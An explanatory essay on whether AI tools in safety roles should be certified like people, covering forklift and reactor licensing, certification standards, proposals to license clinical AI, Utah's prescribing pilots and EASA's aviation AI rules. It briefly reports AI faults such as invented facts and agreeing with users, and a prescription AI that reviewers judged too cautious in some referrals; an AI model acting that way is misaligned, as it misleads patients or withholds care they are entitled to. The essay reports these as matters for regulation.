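# Should AI Tools in Regulated Safety Roles Be Certified for Competence as People Are?

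## How people and machines are approved for safety work

In many dangerous jobs, people may not start work until someone has checked that they can do it safely. In the United States, people who operate the controls of a nuclear reactor need a federal licence, and crane operators on construction sites need a certificate. In Britain, warehouse forklift drivers need training and their employer's permission. These checks are meant to establish competence, the ability to do a defined task safely under real working conditions.

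Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now do parts of the same work, often without any comparable check. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes forklifts that AI drives through automated warehouses and language models that draft risk assessments. The maker of a driverless forklift has to meet the rules for machinery, but nobody gives its software the forklift driver's test. Language models face even fewer checks. A safety adviser may have spent years qualifying to write risk assessments, but no outside body has to approve a language model before it drafts them.

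People disagree about whether this is a gap in the law or just the ordinary difference between a worker and a tool. Regulators have long used one set of methods to approve people and another to approve equipment, and AI tools share some features with each.

### Certificates, licences and permissions

People use the words "certificate" and "licence" loosely, and forklift driving shows how much hangs on the difference. A British trainee takes a basic course, typically of three to five days, passes a test and receives a training certificate. It records that the training happened and what it covered. If the trainee has only practised lifting to three metres, the certificate should carry that limit. No law requires the document, and HSE's *Voluntary accreditation schemes for lift-truck training* warns that people often confuse it with a licence, when "There is no such thing as a lift-truck licence."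 (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace safety.)

Permission to drive comes from the employer. According to HSE's *Section 7*, on driver competence, a driver who has finished the basic course needs training on the particular job and its attachments, then practice in the workplace under close supervision. The employer should give written authorisation only for the types of truck on which the driver has completed all three stages. A driver who changes jobs keeps the certificate as evidence of training, but the authorisation does not transfer to the new employer.

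Certification of a person is a body's formal statement that a named person has met a set standard of knowledge or skill. Unlike a training certificate, it requires the body to test the person against the standard, whoever taught them, and to test or check them again later. In the United States, the Board of Certified Safety Professionals, a private organisation, certifies safety specialists, who must earn points to stay certified. Some points are easy to earn. According to a notice beside Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*, readers can earn them through a quiz on that issue of the magazine.

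A licence, such as the reactor operator's, is legal permission to do work that is forbidden without it, and an authority can limit, suspend or withdraw it. In American usage, licences and certifications differ by who issues them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that government agencies award licences, which carry legal authority to work in an occupation, while non-governmental bodies issue certifications. The distinction blurs when a government makes a private certificate compulsory, as it does for those crane operators, who then cannot legally work without one. Other safety laws require only a "competent person" chosen by the employer.

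### The parts of a full licensing regime

The rules for reactor operators are about as complete as those for any safety job. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* sets out the entry rules and examinations. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), gives the conditions that apply once an operator is licensed.

Applicants need several years of related experience before the NRC will approve them. The plant that will employ them must certify that they have been trained and that it needs an operator. A physician must check them for medical conditions that could cause errors that endanger the public. These entry requirements are meant to catch problems the licensing exam would miss, since someone can know a plant thoroughly and still pass out at the controls.

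The examination has a written part and an operating test, which together are meant to show whether the applicant "has learned to operate a facility competently and safely". The written part tests knowledge of principles and procedures, and the operating test shows whether the applicant can carry out a procedure as well as recite it. The rules on reapplying make it hard to pass by luck and persistence. An applicant must wait two months after a first failure, six months after a second, and two years after the third and each later failure. Every new application must also describe the applicant's extra training since the last one.

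During this process, a trainee may handle the controls without a licence, but only under the direction and in the presence of someone who has one. Before applying for a licence, the trainee must have made at least five significant control changes affecting the reactor's power or chain reaction, either at the plant or on a simulator modelled on it. The supervisor is there to stop mistakes before they do harm. The practice also provides evidence of how the trainee works on ordinary days, which an examination cannot supply.

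Scope of practice means the tasks, settings and degree of independence that a licence allows. An operator's licence covers only the controls it names, at the facility for which the NRC issued it. Directing other operators requires a senior licence, which has its own examination. The danger is in assuming that skill in one setting carries over to another. HSE likewise warns that being able to drive a car does not make someone fit to drive a forklift, and that an operator trained on one type of forklift needs conversion training to use a different type safely.

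A licence also expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the plant. Until then, the holder must requalify repeatedly, in cycles of at most 24 months that include a comprehensive written examination and an operating test every year. (The general term for a repeated check that a certificate holder still meets the standard is recertification.) Operators rehearse events they may never face on the job, such as a loss of coolant, and must keep up with changes to the plant's design. They must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay in practice. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming. These requirements guard against operators forgetting what they learned, and against their knowledge becoming outdated as the plant changes.

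Discipline deals with a different kind of failure, in which an operator can do the job properly but doesn't. A skills test would reveal little about this. The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a licence, and it considers past violations and letters of reprimand when deciding on renewal. The regulations also provide for criminal penalties. Operators must report a felony conviction within 30 days and may not work under the influence of alcohol or drugs.

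Few jobs have all of these measures. British forklift drivers are subject to looser versions of most of them, including refresher training after a near miss or a long break, but they have no licence that can be revoked.

### How equipment gets approved

Product certification is a formal statement that a device or system meets set technical and safety requirements for a stated use. The rules for the bodies that issue such statements are in an international standard, ISO/IEC 17065, which appeared as ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012). (ISO and IEC are the two organisations that write most international technical standards.)

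One device in the British survey is an AI system on refuse trucks that stops the bin lift from operating while a worker is in the danger zone. To get it certified, the maker would first state which trucks and lifts it is for, and in what light and weather, so that buyers don't rely on it where nobody has tried it. Someone would then have to write requirements, such as how reliably the system must detect a crouching person and how fast the lift must stop, so that the maker can't choose an easy standard after seeing the results.

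ISO/IEC 17065 allows certification schemes to gather evidence in several ways. Some schemes test only a single specimen of the product type. Others also audit the maker's quality management and later test samples from the production line and the open market. The certifier must not have designed or made the product, or advised the client on it, because it would then be assessing its own work.

The maker still has two duties after the certificate is issued. It must tell the certifier "without delay" about changes that may affect whether the product still conforms. Under the standard, these include modifications to the product, so a retrained detection model would presumably qualify. The maker must also keep a record of complaints that relate to the requirements, correct the deficiencies and document what it did. If a crew reported that the lift moved while someone stood behind the truck, the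 maker would have to keep the report on file, and the certifier could ask to see it.

Most parts of the system for approving people have some counterpart in this list. The clearest exception is supervised practice, since the general standard does not require a product to begin with a period of supervised use. A certifier can suspend or withdraw a product's certificate, which resembles discipline, though the penalty falls on the maker.

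### Two standards, two kinds of subject

The counterpart for people is ISO/IEC 17024, whose third edition was published in March 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Conformity assessment*, 2026). Like the product standard, it sets rules for certifiers and leaves the content of examinations to each certification scheme. Governments can make a scheme compulsory. Otherwise, whether one exists depends on market demand.

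Under ISO/IEC 17024, a certifier judges a person's competence, defined as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results", by written, oral, practical or observational examination. The certificate's scope is a set of jobs, roles or functions that the holder can perform competently. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier judges whether a product meets specified requirements, and the scope lists the product, the scheme and the dated standards that apply. A person's certificate therefore supports a prediction about how they will do a whole job, based on a sample of their performance, while a product's certificate supports claims only about the specified requirements.

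The definitions in the certification standards place AI tools under products. ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for certifying people, defines ability as a "person's capacity to perform a task", so a machine cannot be a candidate, while ISO/IEC 17065, the product standard, explicitly counts computer programs as products. The new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 has a clause on AI, but it concerns the certifiers' own use of it, as European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* confirms. Under that edition, an AI system may invigilate an examination but not take it. The product standard is also being revised. *Conformity assessment* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, still showed the new text as a draft in autumn 2026, with changes mainly to terms, references and the handling of risk.

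Product certification can still include testing an AI tool for competence. The requirements can come from any standard or regulation named in a certification scheme, and one of them could be a score on the examination that human candidates take. But ISO/IEC 17065 does not specify what the requirements should be, and deciding that is most of the difficulty in certifying an AI tool.

### What AI tools now do in safety work

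Chambers and colleagues, who carried out the British survey for HSE, collected examples of AI use from HSE staff and from an anonymous questionnaire that ran from August to November 2024, mostly through LinkedIn. They removed duplicates, complaints about AI and wish-list items, which left 247 uses in 14 sectors. They sorted these into four groups and a large remainder.

Those groups follow the kind of work. For certification it matters more who acts on the output. An advisory tool is one whose output a person must accept before anything is done, and an autonomous tool acts without a person reviewing each decision first. The survey's examples divide roughly like this:

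| Group | Share of uses | Advisory | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% | Drafting risk assessments and procedures; finding hazard trends in accident reports | None among the examples |
| Control of equipment and process plant | 21.0% | Analysis of process data | Driverless forklifts and quarry vehicles; the bin-lift cut-out; automatic setting of fill limits |
| Occupational monitoring | 16.2% | Camera systems that report missing protective equipment; signs of fatigue | Proximity warnings, arguably |
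| Maintenance systems | 3.6% | Recommended maintenance intervals; signs of failure in inspection images | None clearly described |
| Other | 33.2% | Unsorted | Unsorted |

Proximity warnings are hard to classify. A system that sounds an alarm when a pedestrian gets too close to a vehicle is advisory in the sense that the driver still has to brake. But nobody reviews its decision to sound the alarm or sees when it decides not to.

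The shares are rough. Respondents selected themselves and described their own systems, and the researchers call the result indicative, not representative. The researchers sorted the data with a language-processing model, which chose the right label in 84% of a sample of 100. Some of the shares are also inconsistent. Drone inspections alone make up 6.1% in a finer sorting of the same data, although the researchers describe them as part of maintenance, which totals 3.6%.

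Generating safety documents was the most common specific use, at about a quarter of the total. One company reported that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, writes its safety documents with more than 90% accuracy. Under "assurance", where the company could have listed audits, certification or performance tests, the entry is "N/A". But the company had managers check the documents and kept the tool away from high-risk operations. It also planned to extend AI to inspections, work permits and real-time hazard detection within three years. On that description, the model is an uncertified system, meaning a tool that no outside body has approved for the safety task it is used for. Other respondents reported independent validation, though for some the validator was another part of the same company.

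British law puts the responsibility for all this on the duty-holder, the person or organisation that must control the risk, usually the employer. HSE requires a risk assessment wherever AI affects health and safety at work, and controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. It also polices the supply of workplace machinery that contains AI, and plans new guidance for 2026/27.

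Proposals to change or keep the current system fall into four groups. Some people would license AI as a practitioner. A regulator would examine each tool, have it work under supervision, and grant it a scope of practice that the regulator could later narrow or revoke. Others would certify AI as equipment, against technical and safety requirements for a stated use. A third group would certify only the people who use AI, because they remain responsible for the work. A fourth would require no certificate and rely instead on liability for harm and on measured results.

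## The case for licensing AI as a practitioner

Product certification needs a stated use, which a general-purpose language model, unlike the bin-lift cut-out, does not have. The same model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and advise a patient on living with diabetes, and its next version may do more. Supporters of licensing want regulators to treat such a system roughly as they treat a doctor or nurse.

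The most detailed proposals are medical. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) argues that general-purpose models strain the American rules for medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats such software as a medical device. At the time of that article, it had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. By April 2026 it had authorised no generative models, which compose answers to open-ended requests, according to *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026).

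The way such models make mistakes is another reason to borrow from the licensing of people. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same issue of *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye point out that these models are probabilistic. Their errors can resemble a clinician's, such as a gap in knowledge or a lapse of judgement. Medical boards have long dealt with practitioners who are usually right and whose mistakes nobody can list in advance. The boards examine, supervise and restrict these practitioners and act on complaints, without needing a complete specification of correct behaviour.

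The resemblance between AI and human practitioners has limits. Bressman lists faults that examiners of doctors seldom have to look for, including invented facts, a habit of agreeing with the user, and brittleness, meaning performance can collapse when circumstances change slightly. Supporters also don't want to license every AI tool. Rittenberg and colleagues think existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools. By that reasoning, a driverless forklift would still be regulated as a product, while a language model that drafts risk assessments for any kind of workplace would be a candidate for a licence.

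### Examinations and a residency

Bressman and colleagues propose an AI counterpart to each stage of a clinician's career, in a table reproduced by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. A system would first take "AI national board examinations", which would test it on predefined competencies. It would then work under supervision at an accredited "implementation center", a health system with expertise in AI. Bressman and colleagues call this the AI's residency, after the supervised hospital work that follows medical school. As with trainee reactor operators, the supervised work is meant to provide evidence that an examination cannot.

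The licence would then define which functions the system may perform, for which patients, and with how much independence. A system might interpret images on its own but need a clinician's agreement before changing a treatment. The closest human parallel is a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who needs more supervision for some tasks than for others.

A licensed AI system would still need a hospital's permission before it could be used there. Hospitals already decide which procedures a licensed surgeon may perform on their premises, and they can suspend that permission. Under the proposal, a hospital's AI governance committee would make the same decision about software. The committee could permit narrower use than the licence allows, track results among the hospital's own patients, and switch the model off if those results fell below a threshold.

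Every year the system would have to pass updated benchmarks for each competence, and the board would review measures of its clinical performance. The board would also take complaints, and it could put a system on probation, order a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke the licence. A public database would list the disciplined models. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for a system with a restricted licence or a high-risk function, and the developer would be liable for one that worked more independently.

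The authors would prefer to give all this to a new federal digital licensing board, but they also suggest a version that relies on existing bodies. In that version, the FDA would keep assessing systems before they reached the market, which would spare developers 50 separate state applications. State medical boards would handle later oversight and discipline under a federal coordinator.

### The rural clinic

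Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the approach in April 2026 in the *JAMA* article *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. Their argument starts from the shortage of doctors. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI can help existing clinicians see more patients, but only up to a point, and at the risk of burning them out. Closing a gap of tens of thousands of physicians would require AI that handles a defined part of care with little or no supervision.

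Bergman's example is a rural, federally supported health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. To work there, an AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty examinations. This is a higher standard than people face, since many human candidates pass with scores below the median.

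Next, the system would treat a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for defined work in that setting. For example, it might take medical histories and suggest next steps, but it could not prescribe on its own. The licence would run for a year or two, with monitoring throughout.

Suppose a patient with recurring heartburn currently waits weeks for an appointment. She would instead have an online visit with the AI, which would ask about her symptoms, diet and medicines. The visit might be enough if the problem looked routine and she needed only advice, but a clinician would have to authorise any prescription. If she mentioned trouble swallowing or unexplained weight loss, which can be signs of cancer, the AI should hand her over to a human.

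A clinic without doctors has nobody on site to review the trial cases, authorise the prescriptions or see the patients the AI refers. Clinicians elsewhere could do this remotely, but their number would still limit how many people the clinic can treat. Most of the extra capacity would arrive only when the licence was widened. The evidence for widening it would come from the supervised stage, and a few hundred cases without incident cannot rule out rare harms.

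Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the US health department, paid for by developers' fees. Its certification would bind the states, but they would keep control of scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Clinics would still have to test each system on their own patients. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital prediction tool, to show that a vendor's good results may not carry over to other hospitals.

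Supporters of licensing disagree about the value of examinations. The month the Bergman proposal appeared, Bressman wrote that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can excel at test questions and still behave unpredictably in practice. He wants new tests for the risks particular to AI. If he is right, the median rule would do little to keep bad systems out, and the supervised stage would have to catch whatever the examination missed.

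### Who would hold the licence

A doctor's licence belongs to a particular person, but it is less obvious who should hold the licence for an AI. Bressman and colleagues attach it to the system, so a board could suspend a model. Three legislative texts attach it to a company instead. The Cicero Institute, a think tank, wrote *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) as a model for state legislatures. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which supplies state legislators with model bills, has a draft on its website, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, that follows the Cicero text almost word for word. The third, the Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, is an actual bill with the same basic design. All three create a new type of healthcare provider, which must be "a corporate or legal entity".

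Licensing AI as a practitioner affects who regulates it. The FDA regulates medical devices, while states regulate the practice of medicine, so a state that licenses AI as a provider can claim authority over it. The Cicero bill describes autonomous clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". Bressman doubts that a state can settle who regulates AI by licensing it, because AI that renews prescriptions fits the definition of a device in FDA guidance. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which was still in committee in Congress in April 2026, would let AI prescribe without a human's sign-off in states that approved it.

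Under the Cicero bill, a fully autonomous tool always needs a licence. Most advisory tools do not need one unless people rely on them in place of a clinician's judgement when a patient is critically ill or needs urgent treatment. An applicant needs malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000, and background checks on anyone who owns 10% or more of the company. A company whose AI acts autonomously also needs a doctor as medical director.

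The first licence is provisional, normally for at least two years. To get a full one, the company must show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. Until then, the state can cap patient numbers, confine the service to certain counties, or make a doctor confirm a set number of decisions. But with a doctor's referral, the company may exceed the limits on numbers and places to treat people who live in an area short of health professionals, have a severe illness or cannot get a timely appointment. Some of the limits that could contain early mistakes would therefore not cover the people with the least access to a doctor, although any requirement for a doctor's review would still protect them.

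The Cicero bill also puts pressure on the regulator to approve applications. If the state's licensing director takes more than 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the plan needs a full research-ethics review, the company automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days. The company only has to swear that it meets the minimum requirements. Iowa's bill has the same provision.

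Both bills make it harder to restrict AI than to permit it. Cicero's board would have nine members: four licensed healthcare providers, one member of the public, and four experts in fields such as AI, engineering, ethics or patient safety. The governor could remove any of them at will. The board mostly advises the director, who grants and revokes licences. But a general rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do, or creates a new barrier to entry, needs the votes of two-thirds of the board, or six members, while a rule that gives AI more freedom does not. The four healthcare providers and the public member therefore could not pass a restriction without a vote from one of the other four.

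Iowa's board would have 11 members, only one of whom must be a physician, and it would grant and revoke licences itself. A restriction would need eight votes, but four could be enough to loosen a rule, because six members make a quorum and ordinary decisions need only a majority of those present.

The Cicero Institute defends the two-thirds rule as protection against "professional turf wars", in which doctors restrict AI to protect their incomes. This worry is reasonable for any board whose practitioners decide who may compete with them. But both bills already require written findings that a restriction addresses a real risk to patients and is the least restrictive way to do so. A restriction that met those conditions could still fail if four members opposed it. The two-thirds rule does not apply to action against a single company, so the director, or Iowa's board by an ordinary majority,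 could still suspend a dangerous service.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has come closest to supervised practice for AI, though it has not issued a licence. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers a system that renews prescriptions. The state promises not to take enforcement action over renewals within the agreed terms, and not to discipline doctors merely because their names appear on those renewals. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

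The pilot began in January 2026. A patient verifies their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The permitted drugs still range from vitamin D to blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat.

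In October 2026 Utah let a second company, Nolla Health, go further and issue new prescriptions for acne. Its AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Both pilots loosen supervision in stages:

| Supervision | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
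| A doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A doctor checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

*Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a summary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, puts Doctronic's first stage at 250 renewals for each class of drug, but the agreement puts it at 250 patients in all. With 191 drugs on the list, 250 patients could leave some drugs with only one or two supervised renewals, or none, even if many patients renew several medicines.

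Doctronic did not have to pass an examination first. In its proposal to the state, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Bressman objects to much the same thing in Utah's approach, in which companies choose their own benchmarks and study performance after launch.

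The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April 2026 to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its members argued that each renewal requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without such a decision may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, also raised concerns.

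The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to examine the data and comment on future pilots. Their reply was fair about the first stage but did less to address the later ones, when renewals will reach the pharmacy before a doctor sees them. Officials and the board have since set up a joint working group.

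Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first published results, which cover about five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 66 of those recommendations and asked for more information on the other six. A second doctor then sided with the AI on about four of the six, leaving about two renewals that neither doctor supported on the information collected. The AI referred the remaining 28 or so requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in about nine of them.

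These figures are encouraging for a first stage, but they somewhat overstate the system's performance. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinions could raise the AI's score but not lower it. The state has started an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That might help patients whom the system refers unnecessarily, but the results so far would then describe an earlier version.

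After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In January, Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year, but in August it was still in the first stage.

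Utah nonetheless expanded the programme in October. Besides Nolla's, it approved pilots for more prescription renewals and for pelvic floor therapy plans, all of which could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). It also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). This should make the next results easier to trust.

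### Sanctions, expertise and the word "licensed"

A licence works partly because its holder has something to lose. Doctors who are careless or dishonest may lose their income and reputation, and knowing this encourages care. A model has neither, so critics can fairly ask whether the threat of suspension would have the same effect.

Suspension also protects patients by stopping dangerous work, and this may be easier with software than with people because a board can suspend every copy of a model at once. The board can also order a repair and test it before letting the model return. A regulator might hesitate to suspend a model if thousands of patients depended on it. The Cicero bill tries to limit the disruption by requiring each company to keep a shutdown plan that includes transferring patient data within 72 hours.

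Deterrence has to work on the company, which is a good reason to make the company the licensee. A company can lose its bond, its insurance or its whole business. But the licensee may not control the underlying model. Penn LDI notes that one firm may build a foundation model, another may adapt it and others may add plug-ins. The Cicero bill requires a licensee to keep a record of every version for two years so that investigators can replay a decision, but it exempts parts the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model. In those cases, investigators might be unable to reconstruct the decision that harmed a patient.

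Rittenberg and colleagues call the original proposal "a clever thought experiment" and leave open who should take responsibility for an AI's decisions and who should pay for its errors. The Utah pilot has not settled these questions. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that it is unclear whether the company would bear the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs a prescription (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). Courts have heard few such cases.

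The editorial also asks whether anyone could build bodies like medical boards with the necessary expertise in AI. Doctors can judge whether a renewal was sensible, but may not know how to test an AI system for brittleness or tell whether an update has changed it. Bergman proposes a single federal office, which would need to find AI specialists only once. Cicero and Iowa would put technical experts on state boards. Rittenberg and colleagues expect some central regulation to remain necessary in any case, because someone must assess a model's potential for harm before it reaches patients.

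The public may also misunderstand the title. Under the Cicero bill, a patient would have to acknowledge a notice that begins, "You are receiving care from an Autonomous AI Provider licensed by [State]," and then describes the provider as an AI system without routine human oversight. Many patients would still assume that it had passed the same tests as a licensed doctor, which the bill does not require.

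Utah has been more careful. It does not call its agreement an approval, and Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising without the state's written permission. The trade magazine *Becker's Hospital Review* still titled an explainer *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). A state could reduce the confusion by making each provider tell patients which tasks its licence covers and which tests it passed. A different title for the provider might also help, though patients are unlikely to understand the one in the bills, "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider".

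## The case for certifying AI as equipment

A licensing board has to judge, from an examination and some supervised work, how a person will behave for years. It cannot copy the candidate or look inside their head. With software, engineers can run the same program on a million cases overnight, including emergencies too dangerous to stage with a person. They can freeze the version that passed, so that the tool in service is the one they tested. After an accident, they can replay its inputs, and if they find a fault, the maker can recall or repair every copy. Supporters of equipment certification want regulators to use these advantages, most of which an examination designed for people would waste.

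Repeated trials let engineers put an upper limit on a tool's error rate. Suppose the detector on a refuse truck's bin lift misses a person with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a miss, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one person in 1,000. No forklift driver could sit a test with 3,000 staged near-collisions. But such guarantees are conditional, as Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*. They hold only for a fixed version of the tool, and only if the trials resemble the cases it will encounter in use. A retrained detector has to repeat the trials, and trials in daylight are no evidence of how it works at night.

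The claim that engineers can inspect software is weaker for AI than for ordinary programs. A neural network, the kind of software behind most modern AI, gets its behaviour from training on examples. An engineer can read every number in it and still not know why it classified a crouching worker as a rubbish bag. Aviation has had to face this problem because its rules for ordinary software depend on engineers being able to follow the code.

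### Why aviation needed new rules

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. In a neural network, no particular part implements "detect an aircraft two miles ahead". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier study for European regulators, which found that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

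*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites aviation as proof that regulators can set measurable safety thresholds for very complex systems, which most AI rules lack. But testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest of aviation's thresholds. Europe's proposed rules for AI in aviation define "extremely improbable" as less than once in a billion hours of operation. By the same arithmetic as before, showing this would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Simulators can run many copies at once and faster than real time, but then someone has to show that the simulator is accurate. For conventional software, traceable code and backup systems help make up for what testing cannot show. Neural networks cannot be traced in this way, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to limit both the conditions in which an AI system works and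 the harm it can do.

### From assistance to advanced automation

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. The classification below combines EASA's (2026) summary for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities with the finer divisions in mefby's explainer *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). Some of the examples come from 120magl's drone-trade blog post *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*.

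| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it | Processing sensor data |
| 1A | Sharpens what the person perceives | Makes every decision | Enhanced weather radar |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Makes every decision | Suggested routes |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help the person reach a goal | Oversees it and can override it | Autopilot adjustments under supervision |
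| 2B | Shares a goal and tasks with the person | Oversees it and can override it | Handling several air traffic control tasks |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted | An air taxi with a supervisor on the ground |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Has no part in the operation | An air taxi with no supervisor |

Level 1 covers advisory tools. A Level 2 system is already an autonomous tool, because even if the pilot or controller is watching, they have to notice a mistake in time to undo it.

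The evidence EASA wants depends on this level of authority and on the damage a failure could do. Under the November 2025 proposal, as 120magl describes it, an applicant places each hazard in one of five classes, from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no safety impact), and estimates its likelihood. The class and likelihood determine an assurance level, from AL2 to AL6, which sets the amount of proof required. 120magl suggests that automated taxiing might fall into the middle class and need rigorous testing and a fallback procedure. According to mefby's account of the later concept paper, every applicant must do the initial risk assessment, but the depth of the remaining work varies with the stakes.

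EASA applies the same reasoning to tools used on the ground, such as software that helps a maintenance company plan its inspections. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, if people rely on the output in safety work, EASA thinks the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

This test would also be useful outside aviation. In the British survey, the company that had GPT-4 write its safety documents also had managers check them. A manager who reads a draft can correct its contents but may not notice a hazard the model left out. To count as full and independent verification, the check would have to include looking for hazards without the draft, which would use up much of the time the tool saves.

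### What the November 2025 proposal requires

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, known as NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. (An NPA is a notice of proposed amendment, the draft that the agency puts out for comment.) They cover Levels 1 and 2 and AI that learns from data, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported. According to 120magl, they exclude:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
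- systems that keep learning while in use
- hybrid systems with a high safety impact, which combine machine learning with other kinds of AI
- AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check

Within those limits, the applicant has to describe the system's operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it will work. For a camera that guides landings, this might include the height and angle of approach, the light, the weather and the type of runway. Mefby reports that EASA treats this description as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer can't trace an output to a requirement, but can show that it arose in conditions for which engineers prepared and tested the system.

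The training and test data must represent the whole domain, and the developer must keep the two sets independent, or the system might do well on the test because it has already seen the answers. EASA also told the aviation-training publisher Halldale, for its article *Navigating the Runway*, that organisations would have to track measurable performance indicators in service, detect deviations and keep records that investigators could use. Developers would retrain the model offline and put each new version through a documented change process.

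Showing that the tests cover the domain is hard. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that no safety gaps remain, and suggests dividing the domain into small boxes to see whether each contains enough data. If each variable is split into ten bands, three variables produce 1,000 boxes and ten variables produce ten billion, most of which will be empty however much the developer spends on test flights.

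In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center showed what certification could look like when the domain is small enough to check completely. They worked on two simplified collision-avoidance systems, which advise a pilot to turn, climb or descend. A table lists the correct advice for each situation. For the real systems, the raw tables need hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong.

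Christensen and colleagues compared the network's answer with the table's at every point. The best designs got at least 97% right. They then stored the correct answers for the remaining points in a small table that overrides the network. The combined system gives the right advice at every point in the original table. It takes up almost a thousandth of the original space for horizontal manoeuvres and less than a tenth for vertical ones.

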